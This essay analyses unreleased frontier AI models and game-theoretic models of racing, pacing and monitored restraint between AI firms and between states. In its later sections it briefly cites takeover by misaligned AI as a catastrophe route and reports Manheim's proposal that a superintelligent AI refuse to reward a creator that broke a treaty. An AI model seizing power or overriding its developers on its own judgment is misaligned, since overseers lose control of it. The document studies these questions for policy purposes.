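In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which staff used heavily for coding, agents and data generation but which the company had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it appeared to be more powerful than the company's top model, Mythos. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, also covered a Model 3 and a Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. A rival that relied on METR's assessment could have learned of Model 3 up to three months after it finished training.

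Unreleased models may also affect estimates of how fast Anthropic is progressing. The company tracks its progress with an index that combines benchmark scores. In a technical document on its model Haiku 5.5, it estimated that the index was rising 1.7 times as fast as before October 2025. METR put the figure at 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference could easily be noise.

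The shape of the progress curve may be better evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate, could explain the public models alone. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) That explanation fails once the internal models are included. A rival that saw only the public models might therefore have missed that Anthropic was speeding up.

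The size of the internal models' lead is less clear. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, or about a month of progress. But thezvi suspects the index understates the lead, because Anthropic may not have given an internal model the usual range of general skills.

By November the accounts were more dramatic. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Axios reported that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were far more capable than the public ones, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof is strong evidence of what that model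 can do, but it doesn't show how far the model is ahead of the public ones, because a company can also use far more computing power on a problem than its customers can. An inspector who compared only the models would miss this advantage in computing power, which the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, puts at something like 10,000 times.

A company may keep a model unreleased for reasons other than secret racing. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. But holding a model back for safety also hides it from rivals for longer, and rivals cannot tell from a slower release schedule whether the company's research has slowed too.

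### When firms race and when they pace

Fudenberg and Koh model hidden progress in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026). They begin with two firms that can see each other. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1.

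There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, both firms face a hazard, λ, of a disaster that would end their profits. The hazard lasts until the threshold catches up, even if the firms pause.

In this model, pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g. If g is 0.5, the firms take twice as long to reach any given capability as they would by racing, and they run no risk on the way. So monitoring delays development if it can sustain pacing.

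A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns

profit = exp(αA − βB).

Its own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Suppose that α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5, the discount rate r is 3 and the hazard is constant above the threshold. The outcome then depends on the size of the hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here, only racing is an equilibrium.
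- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, or 0.5 and 1 here, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, only pacing is an equilibrium.

The lower boundary is what each firm gains when both speed up. Racing adds 1 − g to their speed, so each firm's profit grows faster by 0.5 per unit of time. If the hazard is below this boundary, both firms prefer racing to pacing. A promise to pace for ever cannot hold, because whatever its rival does, either firm can race and do at least as well as if both raced.

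The upper boundary is what a firm gains by speeding up alone. A firm that is level with the threshold and slightly ahead of a rival that always races can slow to g for a moment. It then avoids the hazard but gives up profit growth of 1 per unit of time. When the hazard is above 1, slowing down is worthwhile even if the rival never slows, so always racing is no longer the best plan.

Between the boundaries, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a hazard that rises as the frontier moves away from the threshold and is equivalent, for a racing firm, to a constant hazard of 0.9. A leader on the threshold slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then paces too, the slowdown leads to permanent safety, but if the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety. Slowing is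 then worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's current profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. The leader therefore slows only if it expects the rival to pace too.

It can also be too late to start. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level will pause for the threshold to catch up only if they are within about 0.06 of it. Further away, they would face so much danger and lose so much growth while waiting that they prefer to race forever. More patient firms would wait longer, so the limit would be 0.14 if r were 1.5.

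Cooperation doesn't always mean safety either. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when r + λ is less than α, firms in the middle range can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The firms in the worked example are too impatient for this, but more patient firms could keep to such an arrangement and still put everyone in danger.

### How long a firm can race unseen

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each new model stays hidden for a fixed time, L. After that, the firm deploys the model, its rival sees it, and the model begins to affect profits and the hazard. The firms start level, and both are pacing. Each plans to pace as long as its rival appears to be pacing, and to race for ever if it discovers that its rival is not.

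If one firm starts racing in secret while its rival continues to pace for L units of time, the secret racer builds a lead of (1 − g)L. When the rival then races too, both firms move at top speed, so the gap never closes.

The cheater begins to profit when it deploys its better models. For the next L units of time, its rival is still deploying models it developed while pacing, so the cheater's profit grows faster than under pacing by (1 − g)α (here, 1) minus the hazard. After that, the rival's faster progress reduces this gain by (1 − g)β (here, 0.5).

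At a hazard of 0.9, the cheater gains 0.1 per unit of time at first and loses 0.4 per unit of time later. At a hazard of 0.7, it gains 0.3 and then loses only 0.2. A lower hazard makes cheating more attractive in both periods, so rivals have to discover it sooner to deter it.

The value of cheating, in multiples of the firm's initial profit per unit of time, is

B(L) = (1 − e^(−kL))/k + e^(−kL)/(k + (1 − g)β),

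where k = r − α + βg + λ. The first term covers the time before the rival's faster progress reaches its products, and the second covers everything afterwards. Pacing for ever is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)], which is 0.4 in the example. The longest tolerable lag, L*, is the one at which cheating is also worth exactly 0.4.

With a hazard of 0.9, k is 2.4 and the formula becomes

B(L) = 0.4167 − 0.0718 × e^(−2.4L).

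This reaches 0.4 when L is about 0.61. With a hazard of 0.7, the same calculation gives about 0.20. The next table shows the value of cheating at four levels of hazard. Pacing survives wherever that value is at most 0.4.

| Hazard | Rival finds out at once | Lag of 0.3 | Lag of 1 | Rival never finds out | Longest tolerable lag, L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.510 | 0.526 | None |
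| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.411 | 0.445 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.382 | 0.410 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.345 | 0.366 | 0.370 | Any |

At a hazard of 0.4, even instant discovery doesn't deter cheating, because the cheater expects its rival to respond by racing and prefers a race to pacing. Better monitoring can't change that, but a fine or a greater fear of disaster might.

At 1.2, cheating leaves a firm worse off even if its rival never finds out, because the danger to itself outweighs any possible gain. Neither firm needs to threaten the other, and each can match the pace it sees the other set.

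The relevant hazard is how dangerous the firms believe AI to be. If they came to think it was less dangerous, perhaps after several years without incident, a monitoring system that had worked before could become too slow even if the technology had not changed. In *Racing to Ruin*, too, a greater hazard lengthened the tolerable lag.

Faster safety research also makes slow monitoring easier to tolerate, because a firm gains less by racing when pacing is already faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the hazard stays at 0.7, L* rises from 0.20 to about 0.55.

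Short lags make pacing possible, but they don't guarantee it. Racing from the start by both firms is also an equilibrium at every lag. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses profit by falling behind, and it cannot reduce the danger because the rival sets the frontier.

This is true even at a hazard of 1.2, where joint racing is worth 0.313 to each firm and pacing 0.4. It doesn't contradict the rule that only pacing is an equilibrium above 1, because that rule requires a firm's plan to make sense in every situation, including one where the firm is ahead and would do better to slow down. For the version with hidden models, Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test, Nash equilibrium, which requires only that neither firm can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. Two firms that already expect each other to race may therefore need an agreed date to start pacing, as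 well as monitoring.

These lags have no fixed length in months. If one unit of time were a year, L* would be about seven months at a hazard of 0.9 and ten weeks at 0.7, both longer than the six weeks for which Anthropic is known to have kept Mythos Preview to itself. But a discount rate of 3 would then mean that firms valued next year's profit at a twentieth of today's, and a hazard of 0.9 would mean a 59 per cent chance of disaster in a year of racing. The example shows how danger and monitoring interact, but it does not give inspectors a target.

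Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden model has no effect until its developer deploys it. But Model 2 was already helping Anthropic's staff write code and generate data. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the company's use of AI, though with great uncertainty. A company that raced in secret could therefore build its lead faster than Fudenberg and Koh's model allows, which would shorten the tolerable lag.

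The danger can also begin before deployment. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, according to Daily Sabah. A cheater that faced some of the danger before earning anything would have less reason to cheat, so the two omissions have opposite effects on the incentive to cheat. Which matters more depends on how much hidden models speed up research and how much risk they create inside the company.

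Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an evaluator placed inside each company. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that such an evaluator would still need time. METR examined the company's data for about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

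In the worked example, racing is exactly twice as fast as pacing. METR needed a year of benchmark scores to find a change of about that size at Anthropic, and it said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. With only a few months of scores, an evaluator would find it harder to tell a racing company from a pacing one. The lag that matters to a rival therefore includes the time needed to collect enough scores as well as the time before release.

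A rival needs to know whether a company's best internal model is above the agreed path. The evaluator could report this without revealing how the company built the model, so it would not have to publish the kind of detail that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

### A prize that arrives only once

The exponential profit function has no finish line, because each further unit of capability multiplies a firm's profit by the same factor, however advanced the firm already is. A firm that falls behind still earns something. At a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, the secret racer gains a lead of about 0.30 over its rival. By the time the rival's faster progress reaches the market, this lead has raised the secret racer's profit to 84 per cent above what it would have earned under pacing. The rival still earns about three quarters of what it would have earned under pacing.

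In a race for a single prize that always goes to the firm in front, the same lead would secure the prize. Both firms have the same top speed, so once one is ahead, the other cannot catch up by racing, and its threat to race no longer puts the leader's prize at risk. Only the hazard, or another threat such as sanctions or sabotage, would still discourage cheating. If luck meant that a small lead did not always win, the threat to race could also discourage some cheating.

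The profit function also makes L* the same at every stage of development, even though a two-month lag might do little harm when AGI is ten years away and be disastrous when it is three months away.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers profit functions of other shapes in the case where firms can see each other without delay. The firms can then pace permanently only if, at every level of capability they will pass through, each would gain at least as much from continuing to pace as from both starting to race. If profits rise steeply enough near AGI, this condition can fail there after holding at every earlier level, and the firms will know from the start that their pacing cannot last.

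## Restraint as artificial general intelligence comes near

Fudenberg and Koh's models have no finish line. Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon of RAND include one in *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), where the game ends when AGI arrives. The two states in their model might both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but neither can directly observe whether the other is complying.

### Oversight at home comes first

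The RAND game has two stages. In the first, each state decides how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what domestic policy already requires. In each period of the second, until AGI arrives, each state complies, races openly or cheats in secret.

The first stage matters because a government cannot prove its own restraint if it doesn't know who owns the chips on its territory or what its companies are training. RAND therefore recommends that governments treat chip registries, licensing, audits of data centres and incident reporting as part of their security and not only as regulation.

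Both states have to build extra oversight, so they need some trust before restraint begins. Suppose that this oversight lowers each state's payoff by 3 and that mutual restraint raises it by 1 per period. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each period, restraint lasts ten periods on average and gives each state 10. A state that builds oversight while its rival stays opaque loses 3 and gains nothing, so it should build only if it thinks the rival is at least 30 per cent likely to do the same. If the chance of arrival is 15 per cent, restraint gives each state only 6.7 and the required confidence rises to 45 per cent.

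These numbers are invented, but they illustrate RAND's finding that when rivals cannot see each other's progress, mutual doubt can trap them in a race even if both would prefer restraint. In this example, the trap also seems to get harder to escape as AGI approaches.

One opaque state is enough to prevent an agreement, so restraint depends on the state that finds transparency more burdensome. RAND suggests that the rival state might ease this burden through technical assistance or shared monitoring platforms. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, near-term research and state policy can also reduce the cost of later verification and the security concerns about it.

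### Less time to punish

RAND found that verification deters cheating less when AGI appears imminent. A state that cheats risks losing the benefits of future restraint, but those benefits are small if AGI is about to arrive.

A simple illustration, much cruder than RAND's model, shows how this works. Let p be the chance that AGI arrives in a given period. (In the game of Abraham and colleagues, p was the chance that it did not.) The other quantities are:

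- v, each state's gain per period from mutual restraint, compared with mutual racing;
- g, the immediate gain from cheating for one period;
- Δ, the amount that cheating adds to a state's chance of winning if AGI arrives in that period;
- W, the prize, meaning the difference between winning and losing;
- q, the chance that the rival detects the cheating, after which both states race until AGI arrives.

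Cheating brings g at once and, with probability p, an additional chance Δ of winning W. It has a cost only if the rival detects it and AGI has not already arrived, which has a probability of q(1 − p). The cheater then loses v in every remaining period, and on average there are 1/p of those. Restraint therefore holds if

g + pΔW ≤ q(1 − p)v/p.

As p rises, the left side grows because the prize is closer, and the right side shrinks because less time remains for punishment. The next table uses v = 1, g = 0.5, Δ = 0.2 and W = 100.

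| Chance that AGI arrives this period | Gain from cheating | Loss if detection is certain | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | 99 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 19 | 8% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 9 | 28% |
| 15% | 3.5 | 5.7 | 62% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 4 | Even certainty is not enough |

While AGI is distant, even very poor monitoring is enough to sustain restraint. Restraint fails once p exceeds 13.5 per cent if the chance of detection is 50 per cent, or 18.9 per cent if detection is certain. Both limits depend on the size of the prize.

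| Prize, W | Highest p with a 50% chance of detection | Highest p with certain detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 43% |
| 100 | 13.5% | 18.9% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 6.7% |

Monitoring delays the breakdown, and a larger prize brings it forward. When the prize is large, the highest sustainable p is roughly proportional to the square root of q/W, where q is the chance of detection and W is the size of the prize. Doubling the chance of detection from 50 to 100 per cent raises this limit by only about 40 per cent. Detection cannot improve beyond that, but the prize has no upper limit.

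If the states' estimate of p doubles every year and the prize is 100, certain detection sustains restraint for just under six months longer than a 50 per cent chance of detection. Cutting the prize to 10 adds about 14 months, even with a 50 per cent chance of detection. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In this illustration, their argument holds while AGI is distant enough or the prize is small enough.

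The speed of detection matters as much as its reliability. Suppose monitoring always detects cheating, but only after a delay during which the cheater carries on. With a prize of 100, restraint fails above 13.0 per cent if detection takes two periods and above 8.8 per cent if it takes four. Monitoring that catches half of all cheating within one period is therefore slightly better than monitoring that catches all of it after two.

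Daley wants to catch a prohibited training run before the developer can copy the model. The proposal combines checks during training, a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity, and graduated penalties, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

The response has to be fast too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares two ways of using secure devices on AI chips. If the devices only verify what the chips do, a state can suddenly abandon the agreement, but its rival can do the same as soon as it finds out. If the devices enforce limits, a state that has secretly learned to bypass them can build a lead while its rival is still trying to unlock its own chips. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the time available to respond may also shrink during a pause because computing power keeps growing.

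The illustration makes restraint look easier to sustain by assuming that the advantage from cheating lasts only one period. If a cheater kept its lead until AGI arrived, the gain would be g + ΔW, or 20.5, however distant AGI was. Restraint would then fail above 2.4 per cent with a 50 per cent chance of detection and above 4.7 per cent with certain detection.

The illustration also keeps p the same whether the states race or hold back, so it can show when restraint ends but not how much restraint delays AGI.

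### When both sides see the end coming

All these limits assume that each state expects p to stay constant. If both states instead know that p is rising and will permanently pass 18.9 per cent in period 20, restraint will fail then, whatever happens earlier. By backward induction, it also fails in every earlier period. If both states could predict the approach of AGI precisely, they would therefore race from the start rather than only in the final stage.

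Early restraint can survive if the states don't know when the final race will start. Suppose each period brings a 10 per cent chance of a breakthrough that convinces both states that AGI is close, after which they race. Before the breakthrough, each state has less to lose by cheating because it knows the agreement may soon collapse anyway. With a prize of 100, the limit falls from 13.5 to 8.9 per cent when the chance of detection is 50 per cent, and from 18.9 to 14.3 per cent when detection is certain.

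Below these limits, the states hold back while AGI looks distant and race once it looks near. Better monitoring makes the early restraint more robust but does not prevent this final-stage racing. This pattern depends on uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. Tests of AI capabilities might help inspectors catch cheating, but they might also make the arrival date easier to predict, which would weaken the agreement.

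Restraint depends on how close the states believe AGI is, so a false alarm could end an agreement as surely as a real breakthrough. If two states disagree, the one that expects AGI sooner will usually be the first to cheat. Nobody has measured the gains, the prize or the chance of detection for the United States and China, so neither RAND's result nor this illustration can show when an agreement would break down.

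### Fear of a shared catastrophe

A state that cheats may also endanger itself, since a catastrophe caused by its AI would not stop at the border. RAND found that this deters some cheating. In the illustration, let R be the loss that a cheater expects to suffer from the additional danger if AGI arrives in that period. The condition for restraint becomes

g + p(ΔW − R) ≤ q(1 − p)v/p.

With a prize of 100, ΔW is 20. If R is 10, fear cancels half of the prize's attraction. The limits rise from 13.5 to 17.9 per cent if the chance of detection is 50 per cent, and from 18.9 to 25 per cent if detection is certain.

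If R is 25, restraint can last until AGI arrives. Once p is above 10 per cent, cheating isn't worthwhile even if the rival would never find out. Below that level, a 2 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. Punishment deters cheating most when AGI is distant, and fear does so most when AGI is near, so together they could sustain restraint throughout the race.

A state must fear disaster a great deal to hold back. If a disaster would be as bad for the state as winning would be good, it will hold back only if cheating raises the risk of disaster by more than the 20 percentage points that cheating adds here to its chance of winning.

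Some kinds of cheating would add much less risk. RAND distinguishes "purely positional" defections, which aim only at reaching AGI first, and concludes that deterring them requires detection. For example, a state that secretly stockpiled chips might improve its odds without making its AI any less safe. R would then be close to zero, so fear would not deter the state from cheating.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five routes to catastrophe, including a takeover by misaligned AI, the misuse of AI that does what its owners want, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. The routes rest on substantially different assumptions, so dismissing one gives a government little reason to dismiss the rest.

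But even a state that is very afraid may race if it expects its rival to go ahead anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets this out by comparing an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. A state considering a nuclear first strike has a chance π of destroying its enemy's arsenal and gaining V. If it fails, it suffers a disaster of cost D. The attack itself costs I. Striking is worthwhile only if V is greater than

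[I + (1 − π)D] / π.

Suppose π is one half and I is 1. If D is 10, the state attacks only if victory is worth more than 12. If D is 100, victory has to be worth more than 102. The state is therefore less likely to attack when war would be more terrible.

In the AGI race described in *Strategic Preemption*, waiting does not reduce the risk of catastrophe, because if one state waits, its rival takes the gamble instead. The state faces the harm D either way, so D does not affect its choice. If the AGI has the same even chance of working as intended and the loser gets nothing, going first is worthwhile whenever victory is worth more than 2, whether D is 10 or 100. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this a "suicide region", in which both Washington and Beijing know that the technology is unsafe but fear losing the race more.

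This argument is sound if the rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may then be warranted, but they consider this certainty implausible and note that each state can influence what the other does. If the rival is holding back, a state that races creates danger that would not otherwise exist, so D counts again.

Fear can therefore protect an agreement that both sides believe in, but it does little to restore one that has collapsed. Monitoring is still useful when too little time remains for punishment, because a state that fears catastrophe has a reason to hold back if it has good evidence that its rival is still doing so. The evidence must be recent, though, because near the end even a short period of undetected racing could settle the outcome.

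### Dividing the gains after AGI

RAND concludes that when AGI is close, only measures tied to what happens afterwards may still deter cheating. For instance, the states could agree that the winner will share its gains with the loser.

Sharing the prize reduces W, the gap between winning and losing. If the winner hands over 30 per cent of a prize of 100, it keeps 70 and the loser gets 30, so W falls to 40. Restraint then holds for p up to 19.5 per cent if the chance of detection is 50 per cent, and up to 27 per cent if detection is certain. The winner would have to hand over 45 per cent to reduce W to 10.

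The states could also make each one's share of the gains depend on how it behaved before AGI. If a proven cheater forfeited its share or had to pay a penalty, and lost 10 on average as a result, the effect on the formula would be the same as when R is 10. The penalty could still apply if evidence came too late to stop a training run, so tamper-proof records would be valuable even if inspectors read them only afterwards.

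The winner of a race for total dominance could break a promise to share, and the loser could not enforce it. Each state can foresee this, so such a promise may not change its behaviour beforehand.

How serious this problem is depends on how completely the winner dominates. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary gains from advantages that reinforce themselves. If rivals can invest, imitate and redirect resources, an early lead tends to erode, and a winner that still needs trade and allies has reasons to keep a promise to share. These conditions make the promise more believable, but they also make winning less valuable, so the promise is less needed.

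Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that the AI itself should enforce the agreement. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks a treaty on AI deserves a punishment larger than the advantage gained. A superintelligent system that shared human values would understand the agreement and might refuse to reward a creator that had cheated. Manheim thinks a cheater could hardly keep such a well-known agreement out of its system's training data.

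But an AI could know about an agreement without caring about it, and a developer could try to build an AI that was loyal only to its owners. Manheim acknowledges this possibility but argues that it would be self-defeating, because nobody could trust a system that ignored commitments. A government that valued obedience above everything else might disagree. Manheim claims only that the proposal would shift incentives at least marginally, and says it would not be sufficient for safety.

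RAND recommends developing these instruments early, while the threat of punishment can still support them. When AGI is many periods away, a state that refuses to set them up, or withdraws from them, would lose years of mutual restraint. Transferring assets in advance, such as shares in AI companies or control over some computing power, would probably be more credible than promising to pay later, though a sufficiently dominant winner might take those assets back too.

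### The threat of sabotage

A state could also threaten to stop its rival from finishing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks or by covertly degrading a training run, and in the extreme case bomb data centres.

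The threat of sabotage, unlike a threat to resume racing, does not depend on rivals having a long future together. In the illustration, if sabotage has an even chance of stopping a cheater before its work improves its odds of winning, ΔW halves from 20 to 10, and the limits again rise to 17.9 and 25 per cent. If sabotage always worked, the prize would drop out of the formula, leaving only the small immediate gain from cheating.

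Hendrycks and colleagues believe this kind of deterrence already exists, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and no state would want to risk its survival on a rival's success. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make those data centres more transparent.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the red lines for AI development are unclear and that states could not monitor them. It also questions whether sabotage could deny a rival progress. Scher's and Barnett's work on hidden training points to one reason for doubt. As algorithms improve, a project needs fewer chips, and copies of a model can survive in many places, so an attack on the largest data centres might only delay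 AGI.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on nations observing one another's progress, and that doing so reliably is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

The consequences of an error are also much worse than in ordinary verification. Suppose that a breakout occurs in 2 per cent of periods, and that intelligence services detect 90 per cent of breakouts but also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the periods without one. Only 27 per cent of their alarms would be genuine, so a state that attacked after every alarm would hit a complying rival nearly three times out of four. If it waited for better evidence, it might act too late. Inspectors can settle many ambiguous cases by asking for access, but near AGI there may not be time.

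Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the impulse toward sabotage will exist whether or not governments adopt MAIM as a policy. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage, so it is better to stabilise that impulse than to ignore it. This is a good reason for rivals to communicate clearly, but it does not make their intelligence about each other any more accurate.

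It is also uncertain whether the result would be deterrence or actual attacks. If attacks became routine, the race might well slow, but only because each side kept damaging the other's projects. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game researchers use to study when competitors would turn to cyberattacks or military force. The researchers mainly worry that such preventive action could lead to armed conflict and catastrophic escalation.

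Monitoring of data centres can reassure a rival that no breakout is under way, but the rival can use the same information to choose what to attack. A state that expects sabotage therefore has a reason to hide or disperse its chips, which makes any agreement on restraint harder to verify.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Unlike the other remedies, resilience would reduce W without requiring a country to trust its rival or attack it, because a country that could withstand whatever a rival's AGI might do would lose less by finishing second. But if AGI gives its owner the overwhelming power that advocates of racing expect, perhaps no country could become resilient enough in time.

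## A monitored pause while computing power grows

Unlike most proposals for restraint, *AI 2040 Plan A* gives dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters and open their research to view. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is to spread over perhaps a decade what might otherwise happen in one year.

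*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* rejects a permanent pause, arguing that it would almost certainly collapse within years or decades and that the longer it lasted, the greater the risk that someone would secretly build superintelligence.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan models that second worry by calculating how long each country would have to respond to a breakout, and how that time changes as the pause goes on. The model covers the same period as Gan's model of three laboratories, ending when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, figures that the AI Futures Project offered only "for the sake of example" in *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan's pause begins at the start of this period, earlier than Plan A's, and lasts three years instead of five. The results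 therefore apply more to the kind of agreement that Plan A proposes than to its exact timetable.

### Why a six-month lag takes twelve months to close

Catch-up time is how long a follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. In Gan's model, the follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a certain amount of progress each month. Copying, which covers any knowledge that reaches it from the leader, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month.

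While the leader keeps moving, there is always something new to copy. Once it stops, every month of copying leaves less to copy the month after. Let a be the follower's monthly progress from its own research, G the gap when the leader stops and δ the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If a stays constant,

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

Suppose that the follower is six months behind, is keeping pace with the leader and gets 80 per cent of its progress from copying. At that speed it would draw level in six months. But it slows as it catches up and takes a year instead, closing 41 per cent of the gap in the first three months, 28 per cent in the next three, 19 per cent in the three after that and 12 per cent in the last three. By then it has nothing left to copy, so it relies on its own research and moves at a fifth of its original speed.

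Zhang Yiming, founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, seems to have noticed the same thing. He banned the company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reason was that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead.

Gan inferred the 80 per cent figure, which nobody has measured, from the AI Futures Project's estimates of a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months. For a 12-month catch-up time, copying would have to supply 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lag were four months, and 58 per cent if it were eight. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives a share of 81 per cent.

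### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan then has two governments decide whether to pause or advance. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

These payoffs come from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over advanced AI is worth 4, and the two countries split this evenly unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both advance. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A successful breakout, for example, is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2.

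Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. With monitoring, a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme, so the cheater ends up in a race and gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is credible because the country that restarts also gets 1.0, but would get 0.6 if it kept waiting.

Let D be the chance of discovering a breakout within the response window. Cheating doesn't pay if

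3.2 × (1 − D) + 1.0 × D ≤ 2.5,

which means that D must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. At the start of the pause the response window is the full 12 months of catch-up time. Inspectors then need to work at a rate that would uncover a breakout after 31 months on average, or 0.032 findings per month.

Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because that is how much each gains from mutual restraint compared with a race. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 times the monthly rate of findings, so the highest acceptable rate is 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The rate needed at the start is well below this, so an agreement is possible, but it is never guaranteed because mutual racing also remains an equilibrium.

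With these payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a rival, but a rival that attempted a breakout anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. The agreement's safety therefore depends on judging the rival's motives correctly. To cut the chance of success to 10 per cent, the two countries would need 0.19 findings per month, which would cost each of them 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to them. Even if they spent the whole gain of 1.5 on inspectors, a breakout would still succeed about half the time.

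### The clock

During the pause, developers stop improving their models, but computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore begins from the same capability but advances faster.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time, months | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country | Value of the agreement after that cost |
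|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so the agreement fails once the value in the last column drops below that, at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. After two years, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but each country would rather race than pay for it. A government that compared the two countries' best models would see no warning, because the gap between those models has not changed.

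The date moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes one month after discovery | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

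With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement lasts until the three-year pause has too little time left for a breakout to succeed.

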